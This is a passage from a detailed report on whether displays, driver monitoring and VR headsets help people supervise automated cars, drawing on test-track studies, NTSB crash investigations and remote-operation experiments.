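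Among those whose display kept changing, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 on a five-point scale, and perceived safety from 1.4 to 2.2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Mental load fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20. Because the two groups had received the same treatment up to the end of the first day, the effect of the later difference in treatment depends on how much the gap between them widened afterwards. The gap widened for perceived safety and mental load, but for trust the widening was not statistically significant.

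The study measured only user experience, and the researchers leave safety, situation awareness and takeovers to future work. Their participants were passengers in a Level 4 car, which doesn't need a driver to take over within the conditions it is built for, so making them comfortable is a reasonable goal.

For a supervising driver, the same method would be risky because the software searches for the display that people trust most. A setting that hides uncertain detections would probably get better ratings than one that shows them flickering, so the software would favour hiding evidence that the driver needs. A safer version would have to optimise something that people can't measure by rating a ride, such as the number of missed and unnecessary interventions in simulated failures.

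Jansen and colleagues' study raises a similar doubt about longer use. Each morning and evening for three days, 50 people watched videos of real commutes with overlays from real vision software. The software made mistakes, such as unstable pedestrian detections and wrong predictions about who would cross, and participants had mixed reactions to them. Their trust and sense of safety still increased over the three days. If the software was no better on the third day than on the first, the increase reflects familiarity. It would be an improvement only if participants had trusted the software too little at the start, which can't be determined from their ratings.

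### When most warnings are false

A hypothetical display flags situations in which the car may fail. Out of 1,000 situations, the car fails in 20. The display flags 100, including 16 of the 20 failures.

| | Car fails | Car copes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| No flag | 4 | 896 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

This detector is good by most standards. It catches 80 percent of the failures, and a flagged situation is 36 times as likely to end in failure as an unflagged one. But 84 of every 100 flags are false, so a driver who looks up each time will usually find nothing wrong. Kunze and colleagues mention this "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm that is usually false. The driver also learns that the car copes in 896 of the 900 unflagged situations, which is a good reason to relax, but means the driver isn't watching during the four that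 end in failure.

Suppose that a driver without the display would catch 60 percent of failures, or 12 of the 20. With a new display, the driver might catch 90 percent of the flagged failures but only 20 percent of the others, for a total of

$$16 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.2 = 15.2.$$

If the false flags later lead the driver to catch only 60 percent of flagged failures, the total caught falls to 10.4, fewer than with no display. These catch rates are invented. If the driver still catches 20 percent of unflagged failures, the display helps only while they catch more than 70 percent of flagged ones. An hour-long experiment is likely to measure drivers at their most attentive.

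Drivers would be wrong to ignore the flags, even though most are false. With the values in the earlier example, braking was worthwhile if the advice was right more than 13 percent of the time, and these flags are right 16 percent of the time. A needless look at the road also does far less harm than needless braking. The designer should therefore present a flag as a reason to watch the road for a few seconds. A driver who looks and sees nothing has then not been misled, whereas a label such as "failure likely" would be wrong five times out of six.

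Raising the cut-off for a flag reduces false alarms but leaves more failures unflagged. The display might then flag only 30 situations, including 10 of the failures. Two flags in three would be false instead of five in six, but 10 failures would go unflagged. Several levels of warning, like the heartbeat's four, avoid the need for a single cut-off, provided drivers can tell the levels apart and remember what they mean.

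Better automation makes the problem worse, because when failures are rarer, a larger share of the flags are false. If the car fails in only 20 of 100,000 situations, and the failure detector is as good as before at telling failures from successes, it will produce about 8,570 false flags and 16 correct ones, or more than 500 false flags for each correct one. To keep flags credible, the detector has to improve at least as fast as the car.

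### Whether the car's confidence is reliable enough to show

In the heartbeat experiment, the uncertainty came from the simulator's fog setting. A real car would have to estimate its uncertainty, probably in part from its neural networks' confidence scores, which can be wrong.

In 2017, Chuan Guo and others tested a 110-layer network on photographs of 100 kinds of object. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too confident. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen using a separate set of photographs, reduced the gap to about one point. A carmaker can therefore correct much of the overconfidence in scenes like those it has tested.

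The correction is less dependable under other conditions. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and others degraded test pictures with effects such as blur and artificial fog, and found that confidence scores became less reliable as the pictures got worse, even after this kind of correction. Combining several separately trained networks worked best but required more computing. Akshay Dhamija and others reported in 2020 that object detectors often gave unfamiliar kinds of object a familiar label with high confidence. A car with this fault could draw a crisp frame labelled "vehicle" around a kind of object that was missing from its training data.

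Matthias Minderer and others found in 2021 that recent neural network designs were better calibrated than older ones and lost less calibration on unfamiliar pictures. But all these tests used photographs, not the combined cameras, radar and lidar of a moving car, and they don't establish how far a production car's confidence scores can be trusted today.

A confidence score can also be well calibrated on average but badly wrong in the situations that matter. Suppose a car makes 1,000 detections, each with 90 percent confidence, and 900 are correct. The score looks perfectly calibrated. But if 950 of those detections come from clear weather, where 870 are correct, and 50 come from fog, where 30 are correct, then the detections made in fog are right only 60 percent of the time. A carmaker would have to check the scores separately for fog, darkness, low sun and roadworks before showing them to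 drivers, and it can't do this for conditions it hasn't thought of.

Exact percentages would therefore imply more precision than the car's estimates have. A few broad levels are easier to justify, especially if they also use signs that don't depend on the network's own confidence estimate, such as measured visibility, worn lane markings or disagreement between radar and camera.

Drivers can't learn from experience whether the lowest warning level is safe. To be 95 percent sure that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 situations it doesn't flag, someone would have to observe about 30,000 of them without a failure. A driver who has seen a few hundred has good reason to feel safe but almost no evidence about rare failures. A carmaker can collect 30,000 from its fleet, if it can find the failures that the cars didn't detect.

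## Whether better displays can make up for the limits of human monitoring

A driver can look straight at a stationary car, with both hands on the wheel, and still run into it. If this happens often, a display that shows drivers more of the road will do little to help them supervise, because they could already see the hazard.

### Drivers who saw the hazard and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised highly reliable automation for about 30 minutes before a vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation did nothing to avoid. In the two experiments behind the main result, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object.

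In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed those 76 drives in more detail. The cars travelled at up to 70 km/h, and the stationary car in their path was a balloon. The object first came into view beyond a crest, 11 seconds ahead, and then disappeared behind the lead vehicle. When it reappeared, the driver had about three seconds, or 60 metres, to respond.

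The researchers had told all 76 drivers that they must supervise continuously and deal with problems such as objects in the lane. Sixty learned this in classroom training and 16 from written instructions. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often received a reminder on the instrument panel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where the rules required it, their hands on the wheel, but over a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

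| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met a stationary car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met a garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

The groups are too small to rule out a benefit from holding the wheel. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the hands-on rule runs from a crash rate 17 percentage points lower to one 25 points higher. But drivers who had to hold the wheel didn't steer sooner than the others, so the rule doesn't seem to have prepared them to act.

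Victor and colleagues think the drivers crashed because they expected the car to act. After the drive, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected this. Their behaviour fits that explanation, since about a third never put a hand on the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

But drivers gave these answers afterward, and those who had just hit an obstacle had a reason to say they were relying on their car. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may have influenced the trust ratings. Some drivers may also have decided that a garbage bag wasn't worth swerving for. In the larger of the two experiments, 83 percent of drivers steered to avoid the bag, compared with 97 percent when the obstacle was a car. But the crash rate was almost the same for both objects, so this can't explain most of the result. Mistaken expectation is still the most plausible explanation.

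### Whether a planned path would have changed their minds

These drivers had seen the object and knew in general terms what the car couldn't do, but they didn't know that the car would not avoid this one. A planned-path overlay can show that, whereas Victor and colleagues tested reminders and instructions. Their results are strong evidence against relying on general warnings, but much weaker evidence against showing drivers what the car is about to do.

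The difficulty is time. While the lead vehicle was in the way, a planned path would have looked normal, because the car was simply following it. When the object first appeared, it was 206 metres away, and a path extending five seconds ahead at 70 km/h is only 97 metres long. The path would therefore have revealed the problem only when the lead vehicle moved aside. With three seconds left, a driver who brakes at $a$ from speed $v$ has to start within

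$$3 - \frac{v}{2a} = 3 - \frac{19.4}{2 \times 8} \approx 1.8 \text{ seconds}.$$

With gentler braking, at 5 m/s², the driver would have only 1.1 seconds to respond. On average, people judging photographs in *Is my AV crashing?* took longer than that to respond to an unsafe path. A driver who has watched the path for half an hour should be faster, but would still have little time to spare.

Showing the car's planned path might also strengthen a driver's mistaken expectation that the car will avoid everything ahead. Every crash in the table involved a driver who reported high trust, and showing the path increased trust in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. After 30 minutes in which the path always led safely around everything, a driver has more reason to think that it will do so again.

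The best evidence that displaying a path could help comes from the Toyota simulator experiment, in which nearly all the drivers who saw a continuous path avoided the object. Repeating Victor and colleagues' test with and without such a display would show whether drivers can use it in three seconds on a real track.

Some limitations are easier to display because designers know about them in advance. For example, the adaptive cruise control in Ford's hands-free system BlueCruise is designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h). The software can't mark a car it has failed to detect, but above that speed it could display a symbol showing that it won't slow down for stationary vehicles. On a motorway, though, the symbol might stay on for hours, and drivers would probably stop noticing it.

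### Attention over a long drive

Expecting the car to cope is one reason drivers fail to act. Another is that they gradually stop watching. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people in a simulated assisted car had to detect hazards that the automation would miss. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect.

Even in the first ten minutes of a later experiment by members of the same team, drivers detected at best about 88 percent of hazards, according to Rice Magazine. In Rice University (2019), an account of the same work, the psychologist Pat DeLucia suggests that drivers may become complacent as they get used to the car doing the driving. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) found that vigilance declined more steeply with automation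 than without it.

In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) attribute such declines to monotonous motorway driving that gives the driver very little to do. Bainbridge made a similar argument about process operators. If underload is the cause, an overlay could help by giving drivers something relevant to look at, or it could become part of the monotony once they get used to it.

It is uncertain how well these laboratory results apply to ordinary driving. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between classic research on declining vigilance and the tasks researchers use to study it in drivers, as well as major differences between simulator and road experiments. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people perform a detection task while driving four partially automated cars on real roads.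 They noted that nobody had yet established how accurately such a task measures vigilance in this setting. A driver who responds slowly to an artificial signal might still notice a stopped car.

Drivers can also see a hazard and still be slow to act. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator study in which most drivers responded to hazards proactively when driving manually. With hands-off automation, they made their first manoeuvre significantly later and had a shorter time to collision. Waiting to see what the car will do is reasonable when the car usually does the right thing, but it leaves the driver less time to act if the car makes a mistake.

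Expectation and inattention also seem to be linked. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an analysis by Tivesten and others, which found that about 70 percent of the drivers who crashed on the test track had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Slow responses to reminders also indicated a higher risk. The drivers who crashed were looking in the right direction by the time the object appeared, but many may no longer have been supervising effectively. A car might therefore be able to identify a driver at risk from their behaviour long before a hazard appears.

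### What two drivers were doing before they crashed

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal 2024 crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-E drivers were using hands-free BlueCruise. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), includes unusually detailed records from a camera that tracked each driver's gaze.

In San Antonio, the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) at night when it hit a stationary Honda. Moments earlier, a car ahead of it had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, much as the lead vehicle did on the test track. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away. During the last five seconds, the driver looked back and forth between the road and the central screen, which would have been showing navigation.

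| Where the driver looked | Duration | Time left before impact when the glance ended |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s | 3.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s | 0.2 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 s |

To stop in time at 8 m/s², the driver had to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact. Only his first glance at the road came early enough, and it lasted 0.4 seconds. Navigation on the windshield would at least have kept his eyes pointing forward. Given what happened on the test track, that would have made him more likely to react, but wouldn't have ensured that he did.

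BlueCruise's driver monitoring warned a driver after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The San Antonio driver received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the final five seconds, the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

In Philadelphia, a driver impaired by alcohol hit two stationary cars at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The monitoring system recorded her as looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. But an image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators put another person in the same position and had him look at a phone there, the system consistently recorded him as looking at the windshield.

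A camera that can't tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in the same line of sight would probably also be unable to tell whether the driver is watching traffic or reading a message on an AR-HUD. Moving information from the dashboard to the windshield could then reduce distraction warnings without making the driver any more likely to notice a stopped car.

Two crashes can't show how often drivers behave like this, and investigators don't see trips where a driver intervened in time. But the NTSB also cites studies of ordinary driving in which people used devices more and looked away for longer when the automation was on. In one study, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

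### Monitoring, warnings and shared control

A driver has to be looking at the road, notice the hazard and understand that the car won't deal with it. Let the chances of these be $L$, $N$ and $U$, with each later chance calculated only for drivers who have completed the earlier steps. The chance that the driver is in a position to intervene is then

$$P = L \times N \times U.$$

Suppose that $L$ is 0.8, $N$ is 0.9 and $U$ is 0.72, which is roughly the share of test-track drivers who didn't crash. $P$ is 52 percent. It rises to 62 percent if monitoring raises $L$ to 0.95, to 65 percent if a display raises $U$ to 0.9, and to 77 percent with both. Most of these numbers are invented, but they show why monitoring and displays could complement each other. A distracting overlay that lowers $N$ could cancel the gain.

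Monitoring the driver's gaze therefore makes sense as a minimum, provided that brief glances at the road don't reset the timer. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, uses a stricter standard than Ford did. According to NTSB, the Euro NCAP protocol requires a warning after the driver looks away for three seconds. It also requires the car to detect repeated short glances away from the road that add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the timer. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have reset it.

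Monitoring the hands is less informative about attention, but it may help with other kinds of failure. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver holding the wheel might instinctively resist a sudden wrong steering movement. They also describe an experiment by Llaneras and others in which drivers who ignored attention reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. This led to more successful interventions when the car drifted out of its lane without an alert. Neither effect would help much with a stationary obstacle in a straight lane.

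Warnings can escalate from a message to sound and vibration, and finally to automatic braking. If a BlueCruise driver keeps looking away, the car slows to 10 km/h or stops. This protects a driver who has fallen unconscious or refuses to look up, but both NTSB crashes show that a driver can satisfy the system and then become distracted again. An automatic stop after many seconds of inattention also can't replace emergency braking for an obstacle three seconds away.

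A carmaker can also keep the driver involved in the steering. NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) in which steering assistance that yielded more easily to the driver kept the car less precisely centred but improved engagement. The driver can feel when the car is off centre and has a reason to keep correcting it. Like Norman's proposal for collaboration, this gives the driver something to do besides watch. But it works only with hands on the wheel, and the BlueCruise drivers were using a system whose main attraction is hands-free driving.

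How a carmaker designs a system may also affect what drivers expect. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that rates cars, the share of owners comfortable treating their assisted cars as self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent across three manufacturers. The manufacturers may attract different kinds of buyer, so design probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

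Very few experiments compare these measures directly with augmented reality. Gerber and colleagues' results support combining a display with periodic interruptions. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* examines a related approach using recordings of brain activity. Feierle and colleagues found fewer crashes with an AR-HUD than with another display. None of these experiments compared an overlay with strict gaze monitoring over a long assisted drive, so they can't show which prevents more crashes.

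### Letting the driver stop supervising

The most thorough alternative is to let the driver look away and make the car responsible until the driver has taken over. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the hidden balloon car test with 33 drivers who were free to read or use a tablet or phone for 30 minutes. A takeover request came either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the balloon, and drivers pressed two buttons to switch off the automation. The car then played a spoken instruction to drive. Another 15 people steered throughout and had help only with speed and distance.

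None of the 33 drivers crashed. About nine would have hit the balloon if they had crashed as often as the drivers in the earlier experiments who supervised the car and encountered it. The 15 who had steered all along also did better than the supervisors, about four in 15 of whom crashed. Chance is unlikely to explain the lack of crashes among the 33, but the result is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 9 percent.

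The comparison is between separate experiments, and the researchers didn't randomly assign drivers to supervise or look away. All the later participants were also Volvo employees. Still, people who had been ignoring the road for half an hour avoided an obstacle that many supervisors who looked attentive had hit. Pipkorn and colleagues think the request made clear to drivers that they were now responsible. By the time the lead vehicle moved aside, they had their hands on the wheel and the automation was off, so they had no reason to wait for the car to act.

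Extra warning time also helped. With 18 seconds' notice, drivers took about as long to look up, put down what they were doing and take the wheel as they did with nine, so they could use the extra time to prepare. Some drivers who got the early request had begun to brake before the lead vehicle moved aside.

This solution depends on the car detecting that it needs help. In the experiment, the request always came before the lead vehicle moved aside, but a car that fails silently makes no request. An eyes-off car therefore has to handle sudden failures itself, since nobody is watching. The experiment shows that drivers can resume control safely when the car gives them enough notice, but it doesn't show that a car can be reliable enough to let them look away.

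### What rules and ratings reward

Vehicle rules on supervision, such as the UNECE regulations for Level 2 and Level 3, mostly regulate the driver's attention and the car's response to inattention. The European Union has required systems that monitor the driver's gaze and warn of distraction in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026, according to the NTSB. The requirement covers both manual and assisted driving. Euro NCAP makes eye-tracking a condition of its top ratings, and its October 2025 protocols cover phone use, including a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The protocols also test how adaptive cruise control handles a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 130 km/h.

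The United States has no equivalent national standard for driver monitoring. IIHS tests monitoring systems for its own ratings, and both IIHS and Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems. NTSB wants the federal government to require monitoring that detects accumulated short glances and recognises when a driver is looking at a phone instead of the road. It also wants Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active. A new federal standard for emergency braking covers stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night, conditions that NTSB thinks the Fords that crashed probably could not handle.

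None of the requirements that NTSB describes specifically rewards augmented reality. In its six new recommendations, NTSB doesn't ask for a display of what the car has detected or where it plans to go, although "promoting driver engagement by design" could include one. Rules about where drivers look may still favour windshield displays indirectly, because a driver reading one appears to be looking at the road. To reward useful overlays, raters would have to test whether drivers intervene more reliably with them, including when the car has missed the hazard.

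### What carmakers are selling and planning

Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, reports that the industry is concentrating on "Level 2+" systems, which perform much like Level 3 but leave the driver responsible. Given the test-track results, this combination is the most worrying, because the driver sees the car handle almost everything but must still step in when it can't.

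Carmakers also plan systems that would remove the need to watch the road. Ford intends to offer its first eyes-off system in 2028, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). General Motors plans to introduce one the same year on the Cadillac Escalade IQ and later extend it to pickups and other models. Walford reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) that the system will use cameras, radar and lidar and work on highways at first. GM's current hands-free system, Super Cruise, lets drivers look away only briefly.

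GM's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, rejects the Level 3 label. He sees a gap between systems that need a ready human and systems that don't, and says GM intends to skip it. But earlier reports said drivers would have to intervene at motorway exits and in complex city traffic, so the first version may still need good takeover requests.

GM plans turquoise lighting across the dashboard and on the exterior mirrors to show when the system will be in control. This addresses the question that mattered most on the test track, which was whether the driver or the car has to act. GM has also shown a concept car whose display spans the whole dashboard, with navigation on one side and video on the other. None of the displays GM has described are perception overlays.

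## Virtual reality headsets in the car, in remote supervision and in training

A virtual reality headset can place graphics wherever the wearer looks, which no current windshield display can do, but it has to cover the wearer's eyes. How serious a drawback that is depends on what the wearer would otherwise see.

### A headset in the driving seat

The only plausible headset for a supervising driver is one that shows live camera video, because a purely computer-generated scene would leave out anything the car had failed to detect.

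The first loss is at the edges of the view. Sportillo (2019), in *Get Ready for Automated Driving with Mixed Reality*, a doctoral thesis, puts the field of view of one common headset, the HTC Vive, at about 100 degrees across. That is roughly half of what people see without a headset. Suppose another car approaches a junction from the side at 70 km/h, on course to hit a car travelling at 50 km/h. From the driving seat, it stays at an angle of

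$$\arctan\frac{70}{50} \approx 54^\circ$$

from straight ahead, just outside the 50 degrees that the headset shows on each side. Without a headset, the driver might notice the movement in the corner of an eye. With one, the driver has to turn to look. Sportillo points out that a wide view matters less on motorways, where most of the important things are ahead.

Headsets also lose visual detail. On one with 20 pixels per degree, a pedestrian 100 metres away is about 6 pixels wide and 20 high. Someone with normal eyesight can distinguish details about three times as fine.

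Delay has a different effect in a headset than on a windshield. The software can hold back the camera picture until the graphics are ready, so a frame drawn around a pedestrian can fit perfectly, but the driver sees the whole road late. At 120 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres in a 50-millisecond delay, which is small compared with the distance it covers while the driver reacts. The delay matters more when the driver looks around. If the head turns at 100 degrees per second, the picture lags by 5 degrees, and that kind of mismatch between seen and felt movement can make people sick.

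Depth perception probably suffers most at short range. The headset's cameras sit in front of the wearer's eyes, so nearby objects can seem slightly out of place. At longer distances, drivers judge depth mainly from size, movement and perspective, which a camera image preserves. A driver might therefore have more trouble reaching for a switch than judging the gap to a lorry.

Virtual reality headsets can work in a moving car. *On road Virtual Reality* describes tests in which people wore one in a car made to seem automated and found the experience realistic and immersive. The tests were meant to help build a better research simulator, though, not to help anyone supervise a car.

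A headset also hides the driver's eyes from the car's monitoring camera. A headset with its own eye tracking could in principle track the driver's attention better than that camera, because it could detect whether the driver was looking at the road or at a film playing in front of it. But the car would need access to that information.

Loss of power is the hardest problem to design around, because it leaves the driver unable to see the road. If the driver took two seconds to pull the headset off and find the road again, a car at 120 km/h would travel 67 metres in that time. Drivers in Victor and colleagues' track tests had only about three seconds to avoid the obstacle.

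### Drivers who wore headsets in 2024

In February 2024, videos spread of people wearing Apple's Vision Pro in the driving seat of moving Teslas. The headset shows its wearer the surroundings through cameras. One video showed a driver gesturing as if operating something in front of him. CBS News reported that he said he had made the video with friends as a "skit" and had worn the headset for 30 to 40 seconds.

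The US transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, responded that all available driver assistance systems require the driver to be "fully engaged in the driving task at all times", according to a Reuters report reposted in MacDailyNews' *Viral videos of Tesla drivers wearing Apple Vision Pro prompt U.S. government* (2024). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, told Fortune (2024) that driving in a virtual reality headset was "reckless". Apple tells people in its user guide never to use the Vision Pro while operating a moving vehicle, and Tesla says on its website that its assistance features are for an attentive driver with hands on the wheel, as Michigan Public's *Are we living in Black Mirror* (2024) reported.

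Both officials cited the driver's duty to pay attention, not a rule about headsets. UNECE's Level 2 rule is also based on that duty. A driver watching a film in a headset plainly breaks the rule, but one whose headset shows only the road could argue that they are still watching the road. Apple's instructions would forbid this use anyway.

Although the driver may look away at Level 3, a film in a headset is worse than one on the console when the car requests a takeover. UNECE's Level 3 rule requires the car to suspend entertainment on its own screens at that moment, but a car can't stop a film on a headset it isn't connected to. The driver would also have to remove the headset before looking for the hazard.

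### See-through glasses

Glasses with transparent lenses avoid the worst of these problems. The wearer sees the road directly, without camera delay or lost detail, and still sees it if the battery runs out. But the pair Sportillo used, Microsoft's HoloLens, could show graphics in an area of only 30 by 17 degrees, and sunlight made the graphics hard to see outdoors.

That is still three times as wide as the display in a Mercedes-Benz S-Class, and it moves with the wearer's head. But a cyclist 20 degrees to the side would be outside it until the driver turned their head at least 5 degrees that way. A frame around the cyclist could then confirm that the car had detected them, but something else would have to make the driver look.

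Newer glasses have been used on public roads, so far by passengers. *Touring Weilheim in Mixed Reality* (Huebel, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by LP-Research, which sells the tracking system. Passengers toured a Bavarian town wearing lightweight glasses that marked cafes, ancient Roman roads, sharp bends and hidden crossings. The system tracked the car as well as the headset, so some graphics stayed fixed to the cabin and others to the world outside. Huebel expects drivers to benefit from the hazard warnings, but LP-Research reports no test of whether anyone noticed a hazard sooner.

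No published study appears to show that either kind of device makes a supervising driver safer on a real road. A camera-fed headset could show the driver what the car has detected, but it takes away some of the driver's own information about the road. It could also leave less time to act, and drivers can't make much use of their power to override the car while they can't see. Glasses are more reasonable to test, because the driver would still have an ordinary view of the road if the experiment failed.

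### Supervising from a distance

In some driverless services, a person in a control room watches several vehicles and can drive one remotely if it gets stuck. German law, for example, requires human supervision of such vehicles. Remote supervisors don't see the road directly, so a headset doesn't block their view of it.

Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether a headset could replace a control station. They copied a station with four monitors on the wall and a curved one on the table, which the supplier Valeo uses for four vehicles. They then built a virtual replica in an HTC Vive Pro 2 headset, with screens of the same size in the same places.

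In the first study, 16 people used both versions, sometimes only watching the vehicles and sometimes also driving one in a simulated town. Each 15-minute session included 18 alerts that mattered, such as a nearly empty battery, a frozen camera picture or a traffic jam on a vehicle's route. Participants had seven seconds to respond to each with the right keyword, and had to ignore 18 similar alerts that didn't matter.

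| Measure | Monitors | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts missed | 34.5% | 42.2% |
| Average reaction time | 3.35 s | 3.39 s |
| Average distance from the set path when driving | 0.74 m | 0.91 m |
| Workload, out of 100 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| Sickness score | 29.0 | 41.6 |

All the differences except the one in reaction time were statistically significant, and 14 of the 16 participants preferred the monitors. Eight complained of eye strain from the headset's low resolution, and participants found speed limit signs and obstacles harder to make out. However, six felt more focused in the headset because it shut out the room.

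Driving one vehicle while watching the rest did far more harm than the headset. People missed 25 percent of the alerts when they only watched and 52 percent when they also drove. One participant looked for alerts only while waiting at red lights. Kalamkar and colleagues advise against giving both jobs to one person. This is probably their most useful result, because it applies whichever display a company buys.

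The second study dropped the driving and rearranged the information to suit monitoring. Twenty-four people took part, but the analysis covers only 20. The new layout made people about 10 percent faster than the old one on a single large television, but brought no such gain in the headset. The number of missed alerts didn't differ significantly between the displays, and only four of the 24 people preferred the headset.

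For the third study, the researchers added the Meta Quest Pro, a lighter headset with a sharper picture. Of the 24 participants, 16 had been in at least one of the earlier studies. Average reaction times were statistically equivalent, at 2.75 seconds with the new headset and 2.72 with the television. Twelve people preferred the new headset, ten the television and two the old headset. But participants still had less sickness and a lower workload with the television, and those differences could matter more over a full shift than in a 15-minute session.

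The alerts stood in for events that software can't detect, but a frozen picture is much easier to recognise than a car that has misread a junction. The participants were also young and had no operator training. The studies therefore measured how well people notice changes on a screen, not how well they judge an automated car's driving.

### What the cameras and the network allow

Copying flat monitors into a headset leaves most of the headset's capabilities unused. Kalamkar and colleagues used only flat, single-camera views, so participants couldn't look around a vehicle or see it in depth. Their results are good evidence against replacing a working control room with a virtual copy, but only weak evidence against using headsets for remote driving.

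Other tests of remote driving have been more favourable. Kalamkar and colleagues cite work by Hosseini and Lienkamp, who combined camera and lidar data into a headset view of the vehicle's full surroundings. This view significantly improved performance in situations that required precise control. That makes sense, because squeezing past a parked van, unlike checking batteries, requires knowing where all four corners of the vehicle are.

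Gafert, Fröhlich and colleagues (2022) divide the work in the same way in *TeleOperationStation*. In their prototype, the supervisor receives alerts and inspects problems on an ordinary screen or phone, then can put on a headset to drive. They built it around a miniature car with a 120-degree camera on each side, driving among paper buildings so people could crash harmlessly. They present it as a research tool and report no comparison with monitors. Islam and colleagues more recently linked a headset to a robot car, but they designed the system for passengers.

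The camera's resolution limits the detail a headset can show. A camera 1,920 pixels wide that covers 120 degrees supplies 16 pixels per degree, so wrapping its picture around the wearer makes it larger than on a monitor but no sharper. Two cameras side by side could add depth, which four participants in the first study asked for, but this would require sending more data.

The network then adds delay in both directions. If the picture takes $t_{\text{video}}$ to arrive and the command takes $t_{\text{command}}$ to return, a vehicle at speed $v$ travels an extra

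$$d = v\,(t_{\text{video}} + t_{\text{command}})$$

before it responds, on top of the distance it covers while the supervisor reacts. With 150 milliseconds for the video and 50 for the command, that is 1.7 metres at 30 km/h and 2.8 metres at 50. No display can remove this delay.

A headset can make network delay more of a problem, depending on how it gets its picture. If the vehicle sends views in all directions, the headset can turn the picture as soon as the wearer's head turns. If a single camera swivels to follow the wearer, each head movement has to be sent to the camera before the new view can come back. With 200 milliseconds of delay, a head turning at 100 degrees per second would be 20 degrees ahead of the picture, which is likely to make the wearer feel ill. Delay was minimal in Kalamkar and colleagues' simulation, so their driving results are probably better than either display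 would achieve on a real network.

In remote supervision, a headset can improve information about the space around one vehicle and might help the supervisor understand a tight manoeuvre. It doesn't improve the supervisor's authority, which depends on the connection and on the vehicle being able to stop safely if the connection fails. Having enough time to react is the hardest condition to meet with any display. Participants took more than three seconds on average to react to an alert, while a drifting car can leave its lane in less than two. Remote supervision is therefore much more realistic for a vehicle that has stopped and requested help than for one that fails at speed without sending an alert.

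### Practising takeovers before the first drive

Training avoids the problem of the blocked view, because people take the headset off before they drive. *Light Virtual Reality Systems for the Training of Conditionally Automated Vehicle Drivers* (Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of teaching 60 people to use a Level 3 car. Twenty read an eight-slide manual on a laptop, twenty practised in a simulator with a real car cockpit and a television screen, and twenty practised in a headset with a game steering wheel.

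The two practice groups had the same lesson on a straight, empty road. A recorded voice taught them to switch the automation on and off, then guided them through a takeover with 30 seconds' warning. They had 10 seconds to complete the next takeover on their own.

Everyone then drove for about 20 minutes in a more advanced simulator, with dense traffic and a tablet offering games and films. The car requested three takeovers. The first two, for a stationary car and for missing lane markings, came in random order with 10 seconds' warning. The third was always for a sensor failure, with 5 seconds' warning. Sportillo's thesis gives the average times.

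| Training | First request | Second request | Third request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 7.4 s | 6.0 s | 3.2 s |
| Simulator with a real cockpit | 3.8 s | 3.0 s | 2.9 s |
| Headset with a game wheel | 3.3 s | 3.3 s | 2.8 s |

In their first takeover, people who had practised needed about half as long as those who had read the manual. The headset did about as well as the simulator, so the benefit came from practising, not from being surrounded by a virtual scene. The headset still has an advantage, because a driving school or car dealer could afford one and store it in a cupboard.

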